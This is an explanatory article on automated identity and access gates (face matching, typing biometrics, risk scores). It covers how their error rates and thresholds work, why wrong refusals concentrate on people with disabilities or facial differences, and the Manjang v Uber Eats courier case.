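# Automated access decisions: wrong refusals, fairness testing and the right to contest them

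## What is a machine-learned security gate, and how does it err?

A machine-learned security gate is an automated check that uses a rule that software has derived from data to decide whether a person may enter an account, a service or a place. Banks use these gates when customers open accounts, governments when people claim benefits online, and employers when staff log in from home. The software measures something about the attempt, such as a face, typing rhythm or a laptop's location, and turns the measurement into a number. That number is evidence of the person's identity but never proof, so every gate admits some impostors and turns away some people who are who they say they are and are entitled to enter. Turning away such a person is a wrong refusal.

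### Three kinds of gate

The most familiar gate matches a physical trait. Someone opening a bank account on a phone, for example, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the federal government, recruited volunteers to try five commercial products of this type. According to GSA, the volunteers photographed the front and back of an identity card, took a selfie and supplied personal details for checking, on their own and outside a laboratory.

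Other gates match behaviour, a method engineers call behavioural biometrics. A banking app can record how fast a customer types, how hard they press the screen and at what angle they hold the phone, build a profile from these habits, and compare later sessions with it. Behavioural matching is rarely the only check at login. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) classes face recognition as a main way into a system and behavioural matching as a supporting check that runs throughout a session. Repeating the check in this way is called continuous authentication, and about 62% of the 41 studies of phone security that Podapati, Nigam and Das (2025) reviewed in *SoK* involved it.

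A third kind of gate computes a risk score, which uses device, location and activity data to estimate how likely it is that an access attempt is fraudulent. In a common example, a traveller opens their email on a new laptop in a hotel abroad and has to type in a code sent to their phone. Users may not know the gate exists until it stops them. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite a 2021 survey of 208 widely used websites, about 22% of which appeared to use risk-based checks.

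Bot detection belongs with the risk scores. A bot detector checks only whether a human is at the controls, whereas a face matcher checks whether the user is a particular person. Bot detection and identity matching can use the same raw data, such as mouse movements, so they are easy to confuse. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for federal identity services, specifies that the behavioural analytics it requires against automated attacks do not compare a user with a stored template of that user. If a bot detector wrongly refuses someone, enrolling their face or typing again will not help, because the detector never compared them with a stored template.

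Gates also act at different stages. Identity proofing establishes who a new user is. Temoshok and colleagues divide it into three steps: finding the one real person the claimed details belong to, confirming that the documents are genuine, and confirming that the applicant is the person they were issued to. Authentication comes later and checks only that a returning user is the person who enrolled. Face matching and risk scoring can be used at either stage. Behavioural matching needs a stored profile, so it is of little use on a first visit.

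### One attempt, from camera to decision

In the selfie check, the phone first captures an image, which software may reject at once as too dark or blurred. Other components check the document for signs of forgery and look for signs of a live face rather than a photograph held up to the camera. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers, called features. It is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. The matcher computes a score for how similar the lists are, and the gate admits the person if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator.

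A risk-score gate works the same way with different data. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied one on a login service of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year. The model's features were mainly the network address and the browser's description of itself. For each feature, the model divides how common the value is among all users by how common it is in this user's own history, then multiplies the results. Suppose a login comes through a network that carries 2% of all logins but only 0.1% of this user's. That feature multiplies the risk by 20. If the browser appears in 60% of all logins and 95% of the user's own, it multiplies the risk by 0.63, lowering the score to about 12.6.

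The product also includes the chance that an attacker targets this user, divided by the user's share of all legitimate logins. If the operator assumes that attackers are equally likely to target any user, as the Telenor study mostly did, this factor is the average number of logins per user divided by this user's number. Telenor's average was 3.8, so a person with one past login starts with a risk 3.8 times the neutral value and a person with 38 starts at a tenth of it, even if neither has done anything suspicious.

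An unusual logon attempt is not necessarily dangerous. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) makes clear that anomaly scores show that something is unusual but not what it is. A holiday and a stolen password can produce similar scores. The paper also allows for services that treat the score as advice or ignore it.

The gate then has four possible outcomes:

- It admits the user. In the scheme that Wiefling and colleagues describe, this happens at low risk, for example with the usual device in the usual place.
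- It asks for more proof, such as a code sent by email. Security engineers call a demand for stronger or more recent proof step-up authentication, a technique that *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) places alongside continuous authentication.
- It refuses the attempt.
- It locks the account, or one way into it, after repeated failures.

A request for more proof becomes a refusal when the person has lost the phone or can no longer open the old email account needed to provide it.

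NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the volume on authentication, limit failed authentication attempts. A biometric check can fail at most five times in a row, or ten if the system also detects fakes, before the software must delay each further try by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures in all, or 100 with fake detection, the software must switch off the biometric check and offer another method if the user already has one. The general limit for passwords and similar methods is 100 consecutive failures. An attacker can lock out an account's owner by guessing wrongly on purpose, even if the owner has made no mistakes, and the standard suggests ways to prevent this.

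### Two error rates and one threshold

Engineers describe a matcher by two error rates, both of which depend on the threshold *t*. If higher scores mean greater similarity, the false non-match rate, FNMR(*t*), is the share of genuine comparisons that the matcher rejects because they score below *t*. The false match rate, FMR(*t*), is the share of impostor comparisons that it accepts because they score at or above *t*.

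A toy example shows how the two are related. Ten genuine comparisons score 52, 64, 71, 78, 83, 86, 88, 91, 94 and 97. Ten impostor comparisons score 8, 14, 19, 25, 31, 38, 44, 57, 66 and 73.

| Threshold | FNMR (genuine users rejected) | FMR (impostors accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 30% |
| 60 | 10% | 20% |
| 70 | 20% | 10% |
| 80 | 40% | 0% |

Raising the threshold can turn acceptances into rejections, but never the reverse, for both genuine users and impostors. The false non-match rate (FNMR) therefore rises or stays the same, while the false match rate (FMR) falls or stays the same. If genuine and impostor scores overlap, no threshold brings both errors to zero. Only a better matcher or better pictures can do that, by separating the two sets of scores. With a risk score, a high number means suspicion and the gate refuses people above the threshold, so raising the threshold has the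 opposite effect, but the trade-off between the two errors remains.

In the Telenor data, the gate had to challenge a typical user with four past logins at every second login to block 99.5% of simulated attackers who had the right password but came from random addresses around the world. At a blocking rate between 95% and 99%, it challenged that user at every fourth login. Wiefling and colleagues also replayed 87 real account takeovers, in which the attackers resembled their victims far more closely than the simulated ones did. To catch at least 83% of those, the gate had to challenge the typical user at every login. At the 99.5% setting, users with twelve past logins instead of four were challenged only at every fourth login.

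Operators usually prefer to keep impostors out, even if that means refusing some legitimate users. NIST reasons that a rejected user can often try again or use another method. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the next try goes better and that another method exists. The authentication standard requires a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate (FNMR) under 5%. For identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues set the same limit on false matches and a stricter limit of 1% on false non-matches. The authentication standard measures its FMR against impostors who don't try to imitate anyone, so the figure offers little assurance against a skilled forger.

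### The matcher is only one step

A gate's false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it refuses at any step, so it can be much higher than the matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose image capture fails for 4% of genuine users, the document check for 5%, the liveness check for 3% and the matcher for 1%. If the failures are independent, 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 87.6%, of genuine users get through. The gate refuses the other 12.4%, and the matcher, with its FNMR of 1%, contributes the least to that total.

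Real products wrongly reject people at rates closer to the 12% than the 1%. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the GSA trial, in which 3,991 people used their own phones in their own surroundings. The five products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of them. The worst figure is an outlier, as the other four products were between 10.5% and 15.8%, but even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so the trial could not measure how many would have passed on a second try. A live service that allows retries might wrongly reject fewer people.

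Published accuracy figures often come from what the international standard for biometric testing calls a technology evaluation, in which the tester runs an algorithm over an existing set of images. NIST's large face-recognition programme works this way. The GSA trial was instead a scenario evaluation, which tests the complete system on people in person, with problems such as bad lighting. Three of the five products in the trial used matching algorithms that had been through NIST's programme. A vendor may truthfully quote a low FNMR from a technology evaluation for a gate that refuses one applicant in eight.

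### Why most refusals can be wrong

Even a low false rejection rate can produce many wrong refusals, because genuine users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a service sees 1,000,000 genuine logins and 1,000 attacks. If its gate refuses 1% of the genuine logins and stops 99% of the attacks, it wrongly refuses 10,000 logins and stops 990 attacks.

| | Attempts | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
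| Genuine users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |

The gate refuses 10,990 attempts, of which 10,000 come from genuine users, so 91% of its refusals are wrong even though it classifies 99% of genuine attempts and 99% of attacks correctly. Better detection would hardly change this. If the gate stopped all 1,000 attacks, 10,000 of its 11,000 refusals would still be wrong. To make even half of the refusals right while stopping 990 attacks, the operator would have to cut the false rejection rate to about one in a thousand.

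The share of refusals that are wrong depends on the mix of people at the gate. If the same gate screens 900,000 genuine applicants and 100,000 fraudsters, as might happen when criminals flood a benefits scheme, it refuses 9,000 genuine applicants and 99,000 fraudsters. Only about 8% of refusals are then wrong. The gate's error rates alone are therefore not enough to judge how trustworthy a refusal is.

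Ignoring the mix is the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited that argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found it still poorly understood. *Hopper* (2021), a detector of attackers who move between machines inside a company, had a false-positive rate of only 0.12%, but over 396 days and 2.94 million logins that came to 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. Those alarms went to analysts, whereas a gate with the same errors would have stopped someone from working each time.

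At an ordinary consumer service, attacks that get past the password may be rarer still. Telenor's security team identified 87 takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, roughly one in 144,000. A gate that wrongly refused 1% of genuine logins would block about 125,000 of them to stop at most 87 takeovers. The team surely missed some takeovers, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, more than 93% of refusals would be wrong. Another 18.8 million login attempts had already failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to risk scoring, and an unknown share of those were also attacks.

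An operator can know about a gate's errors and still keep it as it is. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) assigns separate costs to admitting an impostor, refusing a genuine customer and asking for more proof, and has the system choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If the system can only admit or refuse, and a fraud costs the bank $990 while a wrong refusal costs it $10 in lost business, refusing is cheaper once the chance of fraud exceeds 1%. Right at that threshold, 99 of every 100 people refused are genuine. This calculation leaves out the customer's own loss, which may be far larger than the bank's $10.

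The 1% refusal rate is also an average over all logins. If refusals were random, someone who logs in daily could expect three or four a year, which would be irritating. In practice, gates refuse people with unusual bodies or habits more often, so some users are refused repeatedly.

### What a refused person may want

Most people who are refused access just want to get in, so any fallback route that works will satisfy them, such as an emailed code, a visit to a branch or a call with a trusted referee, someone trained to help establish an applicant's identity when the standard process fails. The route must also resist impostors. Blessing and colleagues note that making an account easier for its user to recover also makes it easier for an attacker to take over.

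Some also want an explanation. A person told only "We could not verify you" cannot tell whether to clean the camera lens, renew the licence or turn off a privacy tool that hides their location. An explanation can help them succeed on the next attempt or give them grounds for a complaint, but it does not itself grant access.

Correcting the error is separate from getting the person in, and is the easiest step to overlook, because someone who has got in by another route may assume the problem is solved. Temoshok and colleagues require identity services to check every applicant against death records. Until somebody corrects the record, a person wrongly listed as dead could persuade a referee at one agency to admit them and still fail the same check at another. Sometimes the record is accurate and the model is at fault because it scores certain kinds of faces or typing badly. Changing one person's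 file won't fix that, so the operator has to retrain the model, replace it or move the threshold.

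## Why do gates refuse people whose behaviour or body is unusual?

A gate compares each person with something recorded earlier, either the user's own profile or a pattern that a model learned from other people. An honest user can differ greatly from that record because of a tremor, an injury, a new phone or poor lighting. Some of these causes are gone by the next attempt, but when one lasts, the gate refuses the same person repeatedly while the operator's average error rate stays low.

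### How an average hides repeated refusals

Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 0.2% of login attempts by 98% of its users and 40% of attempts by the other 2%. If everyone logs in equally often, the overall false rejection rate is 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 1%. An operator who sees only the overall rate could reasonably conclude that the gate works well for everyone, because the figure doesn't show that about 80% of the refusals fall on the small group. With one login a day, a person in the small group would be refused about 146 times a year, compared with less than once for a person in the large group.

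Retries would solve much of the problem if each attempt were independent of the last. Three tries would then cut the 40% failure rate to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Failures may be independent when a selfie blurs because the user was in a hurry. But suppose the 40% comes from a tremor that is severe on two days out of five. On those days all three tries fail, so the rate stays at 40%, and each failure brings the user closer to a lockout. NIST's reasoning that a rejected user can often try again doesn't hold for people with such a tremor.

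Real errors can be just as concentrated. Harvey (2019), in *Biometric quality and its impact on template ageing*, studied fingerprints that 358 people gave on several scanners over seven years. Harvey set the thresholds so that the matchers rejected 5% of genuine comparisons overall, and found that 29 of the 879 enrolled fingers produced half of these false non-matches. Harvey's counts imply a false non-match rate (FNMR) of about 29% for those fingers and 2.8% for the rest. For the worst finger it was 76%. Harvey chose the 5% setting partly to get enough errors to study, so a working gate might refuse fewer people. An average error rate would still hide the same kind of imbalance.

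### Doddington's goats

Biometrics researchers call users whom a system persistently fails to recognise "goats". Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, defined the term for speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices. Sheep are ordinary speakers whom systems recognise well, and goats account for a disproportionate share of the misses. Lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. Doddington and colleagues warn that goats are an especially important problem for entry control, where every user needs reliable access.

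Doddington and colleagues tested whether "goats", speakers who are unusually hard for a system to recognise, exist, using telephone speech from a 1998 NIST evaluation. They kept only recordings of women made with one type of microphone, so that differences in equipment would not be mistaken for differences between speakers. They then tested whether the genuine scores of the 39 speakers with at least five test recordings each could all have come from one distribution. Two statistical tests rejected this hypothesis at the 1% significance level.

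The paper also reports that the most goat-like quarter of these speakers caused 75% of the misses. This figure is weaker evidence than the statistical tests, because the data held only 535 genuine trials, and the 1% miss rate used for the calculation would amount to about five misses. The speakers were also ranked using the same scores that determined the misses, so those with misses would tend to rank as more goat-like even if the misses happened by chance.

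Doddington and colleagues doubted that "goats", people whose voices a system often fails to recognise, form a separate class. They thought it more likely that speakers lie on a continuum, and that some of the differences might come from factors such as the type of phone a person used.

Later researchers have mostly agreed that users differ, but have disputed whether being a goat is a property of the person. Wittman, Davis and Flynn (2006), in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, found goats, but tested only one algorithm on one set of face photographs. Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *Biometric zoos*, asked whether a goat for one algorithm and data set is also a goat for another.

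Fingers that cause errors on one scanner seem largely to cause them on others. Of the 29 fingers Harvey identified as problematic, 28 were also among the worst on more than one individual scanner, and the finger with the most errors was among the worst on nine out of ten. Irises seem less consistent across systems. Popescu-Bodorin, Balas and Motoc (2012), in *The Biometric Menagerie*, ran 12 tests on a single iris database, varying the size of the iris code, the software that produced it and the decision rule. Membership of the animal classes changed with these settings. They argue that the labels describe stored templates rather than people, and that engineers should recalibrate the system instead of sorting its users.

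*Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) cites an earlier finding, from one commercial system, that a face's category in the "biometric menagerie", which groups people by the matching errors they tend to cause, changes easily with the lighting. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) says that each biometric has its own "goats", the people it often fails to recognise, so someone whose fingerprints fail may have no trouble with a face check.

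The evidence for fixed types of typist is modest, though typing, as a behaviour, might be expected to depend more on the person. In *Classifying Biometric Systems Users among the Doddington Zoo*, Migdal, Magotti and Rosenberger classified 110 people separately on each of the five passphrases they typed. On average, a person's most common label applied to about 80% of the phrases. But the method classed about 70% of people as sheep, so random labels in the same proportions would score a little over 70%.

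The evidence suggests that "goat" best describes a person using a particular system under particular conditions. If the person, the system or the conditions change, a goat can become a sheep, or the reverse.

### Too few samples

A typing gate has to learn a user's usual timings and how much they vary. Migdal and colleagues built each profile from three samples to spare users effort, although they note that more samples improve recognition. Three samples can badly understate how much a person's timings vary.

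Suppose a user holds down a certain key for 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20. At enrolment, the three samples happen to be 95, 100 and 105 milliseconds, so the gate calculates a standard deviation of 5. Later the user holds the key for 120 milliseconds, which is normal for them. The gate calculates that this is four standard deviations from the mean, when the true figure is one. A real gate combines many timings, but it can underestimate the variation in each of them in the same way.

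Collecting more samples in the same sitting would only partly help, because they would all come from the same keyboard, chair and time of day. They would not show how the user types when tired or standing on a train. Risk scores have a similar weakness with people who rarely log in, as the Telenor data showed.

### More variation than the model allows

Some people vary a great deal from day to day, and even a large profile does not remove the difficulty. Sae-Bae and Memon (2022), in *Distinguishability of keystroke dynamic template*, describe a common way to allow for this. The gate takes each timing, finds how far it is from the user's mean, divides the difference by that user's own standard deviation, and averages the results:

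distance = average of |timing − mean| ÷ standard deviation

The system accepts an attempt if its distance from the typist's usual timing is below the threshold. If a steady typist with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds is 30 milliseconds off on every key, the distance is 3. For a variable typist with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the same difference gives a distance of 1.

This adjustment protects variable typists from refusals, but it also makes their accounts less secure. The gate accepts a wider range of timings for them, so an impostor is more likely to fall within it. Sae-Bae and Memon found that accounts with more variable profiles accepted more impostors at a given threshold. If a designer applied the same tolerance to everyone, the gate would refuse variable typists more often, so a gate that relies on typing alone gives these users either less security or less access.

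Typing is also a noisy signal for people in general. In one data set that Sae-Bae and Memon used, each of 51 people supplied 200 samples for their profile, far more than a bank could ask of a customer. The matchers still had equal error rates of 16% to 17%, meaning that they rejected about one in six genuine samples and accepted about one in six impostor samples at the threshold where those two rates were equal.

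### Change after enrolment

A stored profile becomes outdated as a person's body changes, unless the operator updates it. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST lists the remaining causes of face recognition errors as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children's faces and injury (Grother, 2026).

A person whom an older gate refuses because their face has aged might pass a gate with newer software, even with the same old photograph. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match.

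Illness can alter behaviour as well as appearance. The best evidence concerns Parkinson's disease, which causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies of whether typing and tapping can reveal neurological and psychiatric disorders, and combined results from 25 of them. For Parkinson's disease, the pooled area under the curve was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.88). This means that if you picked one patient and one person without the disease at random, the model would give the patient the higher disease score about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

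The results varied widely between studies, so 0.85 is a poor prediction for any particular setting. Across all the disorders, the AUC was 0.89 for data from clinics and 0.82 for data from daily life. But the physical changes behind these figures are plausible and specific. In individual studies from the review, people with Parkinson's held keys down for longer and less consistently, left longer gaps between keys and pressed more lightly.

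Typing gates rely on the same signals. For example, the matchers that Sae-Bae and Memon tested use how long each key is held down and the time between keys. This suggests that Parkinson's disease can make a person's typing differ from a profile recorded before the illness, and that less consistent typing can make even a recent profile harder to match.

Alfalahi and colleagues did not measure refusals, however, and a diagnosis does not necessarily lead to one. The studies they reviewed mainly compared patients with other people, whereas a gate compares a person's typing with their own earlier typing. Someone who enrolled after the symptoms began, and whose typing has since been steady, might have no trouble. The risk should be greater when the disease progresses or when symptoms rise and fall with medication. One study in the review had promising results in using typing to detect whether patients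 were responding to levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug. The review also describes slower or more variable typing in mild cognitive impairment and slower typing in bipolar disorder, so the problem may not be limited to Parkinson's.

A gate can also fail to recognise someone whose body has not changed. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually through motion sensors. *Security, Privacy, and Usability in Continuous Authentication* (Baig and Eskeland, 2021) cites a study in which the equal error rate was 5% with a sensor on the ankle, 7.3% in a pocket, 10% on the arm and 13% on the hip. The comparison is rough because different numbers of people wore the sensor in each place, but it suggests that someone who moves their phone from a pocket to a belt could be mistaken for someone else. Changing to a phone with a different size, weight or sensor could have a similar effect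 on systems that recognise people by touch or motion.

### Poor light and hidden faces

Face recognition can refuse someone because of a difference that has little to do with their body. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz, 2026) describes a test of software that checks the user's face once a second and locks the device if its confidence drops too low. Twenty-five volunteers aged 20 to 64 enrolled in good light with their heads turned in five directions. Each then typed for three minutes on an iPhone and on a MacBook, which served as the desktop platform, under three conditions: good light, good light with repeated head turns, and a dark room with one lamp to the side. Afterwards, 24 of them made five-minute recordings on their own phones in daily life.

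| Setting | Recordings | False lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone in the laboratory, all three conditions | 75 | 0 |
| Desktop, good light with or without head turns | 50 | 0 |
| Desktop, low light | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Own phone in daily life | 121 | 27 (22.3%) |
| Own phone in daily life, lower threshold | 121 | 10 (8.3%) |

Both laboratory lockouts happened on the desktop in low light. Palmetshofer and colleagues suggest that the MacBook's noisier webcam picture may explain them, but two lockouts are too few to show that one device is worse. Low light reduced the software's confidence on both devices, and the researchers conclude that conditions matter more than the type of device.

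The software locked out no genuine phone users in the laboratory, but it locked them out in 27 of the everyday recordings, more than a fifth of the total. The face was partly hidden or out of view in 21 of those 27, for example because of a hand, food, headwear or the angle of the phone. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cut the false lockouts to ten. The software still locked out every impostor, but took 20 seconds on average instead of 9. None of the impostors tried to avoid detection, so one who did might do better.

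Under the software's formula, a small but lasting difference can also lock a user out repeatedly. The software keeps a trust score that starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the similarity between the current face and the enrolled one. The device locks when trust falls below 0.5. If a user's face consistently scores 0.55, trust never falls that far. If it consistently scores 0.45, perhaps because of a scar or a phone mounted low on a wheelchair, the device locks after about 108 seconds. The user can unlock it with a PIN, but it locks again after about another 108 seconds.

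The published rates don't show whether this happened to anyone in the trial. Palmetshofer and colleagues counted lockouts per recording, and each person made between four and eight recordings, so the 27 lockouts could have come from a handful of people or from nearly everyone. The researchers also acknowledge that their volunteers were not very diverse.

### Few similar people in the training data

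A face matcher learns from examples which differences to ignore, such as a smile or a new haircut, and which ones indicate another person. If the examples include few people with facial paralysis, the matcher may not learn how much one such face can change between photographs, and may give two pictures of the same person a low score.

*Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues, 2021) summarises research and expert opinion. Unbalanced training data can cause unequal error rates between groups, but several studies have found that balancing the data may not be enough to fix them. The experts also caution that lower scores do not always lead to more refusals. If a group's genuine scores are lower than average but still well above the threshold, its members get in as easily as anyone else.

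It is often hard to separate the effect of training data from the effect of the body. Harvey's 29 problem fingers belonged to 21 people, mostly older and mostly women. Older skin is less elastic and has had more time to be damaged, which could make the prints harder to read. But a matcher trained mainly on police fingerprint records might also work best for younger men, and a sensor's size might suit some fingers better than others. Harvey leaves the question open. The cause matters because developers can collect better training data but can't change people's skin.

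### Steps that demand a particular action

A gate may also reject a person's picture for poor quality before it compares any faces. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which face recognition should work. It covers lighting, blur, closed eyes and anything that hides the face, and one version allows the head to turn or nod by only 5 degrees and to tilt by 8. Today's best algorithms can match faces at much more extreme angles, so a picture rejected for the angle of the head might still have been matched.

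Users with a tremor may blur every picture the gate takes. Blind users may struggle to centre their face in a frame they can't see, and people with certain neck conditions may be unable to hold their head straight. Some gates also check that the user is a live person, for example by asking them to blink or turn their head within a few seconds. People who can't close one eye, can't see the instruction or react slowly fail this check. Trying again is likely to fail for the same reason, because the requirements are the same. These failures follow from the design of the checks, but matcher error rates don't measure how often they happen.

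### Assistive technology and shared devices

Some disabled people enter text without typing on a standard keyboard. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, and a switch device lets a user choose letters as a highlight moves across the screen at a regular pace. A typing gate then has no normal key timings to compare, and a bot detector could mistake the sudden text or regular rhythm for a script. Someone who types on good days and dictates on bad ones produces two very different patterns, and a profile learned from only one will not fit the other.

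Help from another person causes a similar problem. If a daughter types for her father while he sits beside her, a behavioural gate may correctly detect that someone else is typing, but it cannot detect that he is there and has asked her to do so.

Shared computers can raise a risk score even if the user does everything alone. In the Telenor model, logging in with a familiar browser lowers the user's risk. Suppose someone has no computer and uses whichever machine is free at a library or a shelter. If a browser accounts for 60% of all logins but only 10% of theirs, using it multiplies their risk by 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. Further logins will not bring this down as long as the person keeps moving between machines.

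## What happens to people who are wrongly refused?

The consequences of a wrong refusal depend on what the person is refused access to and whether they have another way in. A traveller whose face a passport gate doesn't recognise may lose ten minutes while an officer checks the passport, but a courier locked out of a work app may lose months of pay. Some people find the refusal humiliating, and some stop trying. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, a small survey and a lawsuit, which show what can happen but not how often. A large experiment in India provides more reliable numbers.

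### Giving up security to keep access

Lewis and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *I...Got my Nose-Print. But it Wasn’t Accurate*, interviewed eight American adults with upper extremity impairment about how they got into their own phones, tablets and computers. Upper extremity impairment means limited strength, movement or control in the arms, hands or fingers. Four of the participants had cerebral palsy. The others had multiple sclerosis, a spinal cord injury, weakness after Guillain-Barré syndrome, or amputations below both elbows.

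Most participants relied on passwords and PINs, and only two used biometrics. Their trouble with passwords is still relevant to biometric gates, because a password or PIN is a common fallback when a face or fingerprint scan fails. One woman found her phone's fingerprint reader much easier than typing, but said of the backup methods, "they're all awful".

Participants had trouble at every stage. One man, who types with his toes, needed a friend to hold his tablet's camera near his face during enrolment because he moves involuntarily. He now logs in by putting the tablet on the floor and leaning over it. He also tried and failed to register a toe on his phone's fingerprint sensor. A woman whose fingerprint had not worked registered her nose instead, but the phone did not recognise it reliably. Another participant restarts her computer after two wrong passwords to avoid a lockout, then has to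 wait for it to start up.

Others had less trouble. Four of the eight said their devices allowed enough retries, and both biometric users preferred biometrics to passwords.

Several participants kept their access by weakening their security. One replaced a long password with a four-digit PIN, another chose characters that sit close together on the keyboard, and a third gave his PIN to his caregiver. Two had switched off authentication on every device they used. One of these, the woman who had tried using her nose, later got a phone with face recognition, but said it could register only five faces and she had more than five helpers. The other speaks through a tablet that she controls with her eyes, and she worried that a login would delay her when she needed to say something.

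Anyone who picks up a device with no password can open it. One participant had lost such a phone, and the exposure of his personal information led to financial trouble. *Areas of Strategic Visibility* (Mankoff, Kasnitz and colleagues, 2021), a position statement by disability and technology researchers, describes a similar case in which a shop customer could not reach the signature tablet and had to ask a stranger to forge their signature.

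Eight interviews are too few to show how common these compromises are. Lewis and Venkatasubramanian recruited largely through a non-profit that provides assistive technology, so their participants may use technology more than most people with similar impairments. They also asked about personal devices, whose owners can often turn off the access check, while a bank's customers usually can't.

### Delay and embarrassment at the border

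Face Equality International, a campaign group for people with facial differences, ran an online survey in 2024 and published the results as *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*. It analysed 60 responses, six of them incomplete. Respondents' conditions included burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis and reconstruction after cancer. Among those who had tried automated passport gates, 12% said the gates never worked for them, 23% said they worked occasionally, 23% sometimes and 27% always.

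When a passport gate fails, a border officer can usually check the traveller instead, so the delay is limited. But for some respondents the officer's check was the worst part, because it meant having their faces inspected or discussed in public. One respondent gets nervous before every border crossing because officers tend to comment on their face or ask what happened to it. They ask companions to go through the gate after them, so that someone is still on the same side if they need help. Another described an officer calling over a colleague for her opinion on whether the respondent's face matched the document.

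At most 60 people answered the question, so the 12% for whom passport gates never worked were no more than seven people. Face Equality International does not claim that the sample is representative. It recruited through its own social media channels and those of members and activists, which may have attracted people with bad experiences to report. It did not survey people without facial differences, so the results cannot show how much worse the gates work for people who have them.

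The survey is more useful as evidence of what these failures lead to. Some people who rated their own difference as barely noticeable also reported problems, which suggests that problems aren't limited to people with very visible differences.

### People who stop trying

When face recognition fails in a bank app, no staff member is there to step in. Among respondents who had used face recognition in bank apps or similar secure apps, 14% said it never worked and 21% said it worked every time. One respondent was locked out until the bank had its head office disable the face check. Another could not complete the biometric setup, so could not make transfers. A third respondent had given up on face recognition, could not use fingerprint recognition either, and dreaded the day when banks would accept only biometrics.

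Some respondents lost access to healthcare or work. One could not register with an online medical service because its software did not match their face to their identity document. They could not find a person to help, filed a support request and then gave up. Another had a job offer that depended on a criminal-record check, but the identity apps did not accept their face as real. This respondent said the problem was reducing their income.

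These are individual accounts, and respondents could not always tell whether the software had failed because of their face or for an unrelated reason. But the magazine WIRED heard similar accounts from people with facial differences for an October 2025 report, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *Failures in Face Recognition* (2025). Some said failed face checks had kept them out of public services, and others said they had struggled to use financial services. Schneier blames engineers who considered too narrow a range of faces, and calls for backup systems that are easy to access.

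In 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to identity checks that require people to blink, according to *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026). *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a British government office that oversees digital identity services found that providers had improved accessibility but still had gaps in their alternatives to biometrics.

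When wrongly refused people give up, a gate's measured error rate can fall even if the gate is no better. Suppose 1,000 genuine customers try a bank's face check in January and it refuses 50, a false rejection rate of 5%. Forty of the 50 give up. In February the remaining 960 customers try the same check again, and it refuses only the ten who failed before. The false rejection rate falls to about 1%, and a manager who sees only the monthly rates might believe the problem is almost solved.

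### A courier who lost his work

The best-documented individual case is that of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent who began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Uber's app required him to take selfies, which either software or human reviewers compared with his profile photo. He could not get work without access to the app.

On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber emailed Manjang to say it had permanently suspended him because he had shared his account with others. Less than three hours later, he received a message saying he had failed a face check. He denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm seemed unable to recognise him, and asked for a person to look at his photos. The next day Uber confirmed its decision, citing "continued mismatches".

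Uber gave a different explanation after Manjang brought a claim for race discrimination. The Employment Tribunals' preliminary judgment, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), sets out each side's account. According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and passed all but one, on 1 December 2020, when the reviewers decided that a selfie did not show him.

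That failure stayed on his record. Uber said that in late April its systems flagged four login attempts because their times and locations suggested that more than one person was using the account, and that this triggered the deactivation. When staff later recovered the December selfie, they concluded that it was dark but probably showed Manjang.

If Uber's account is correct, a human mistake in December and a risk flag in April together caused the suspension, and the face-matching software did not. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped pay for the claim and gives a different account. In its *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the suspension follows a failed recognition check and an automated process.

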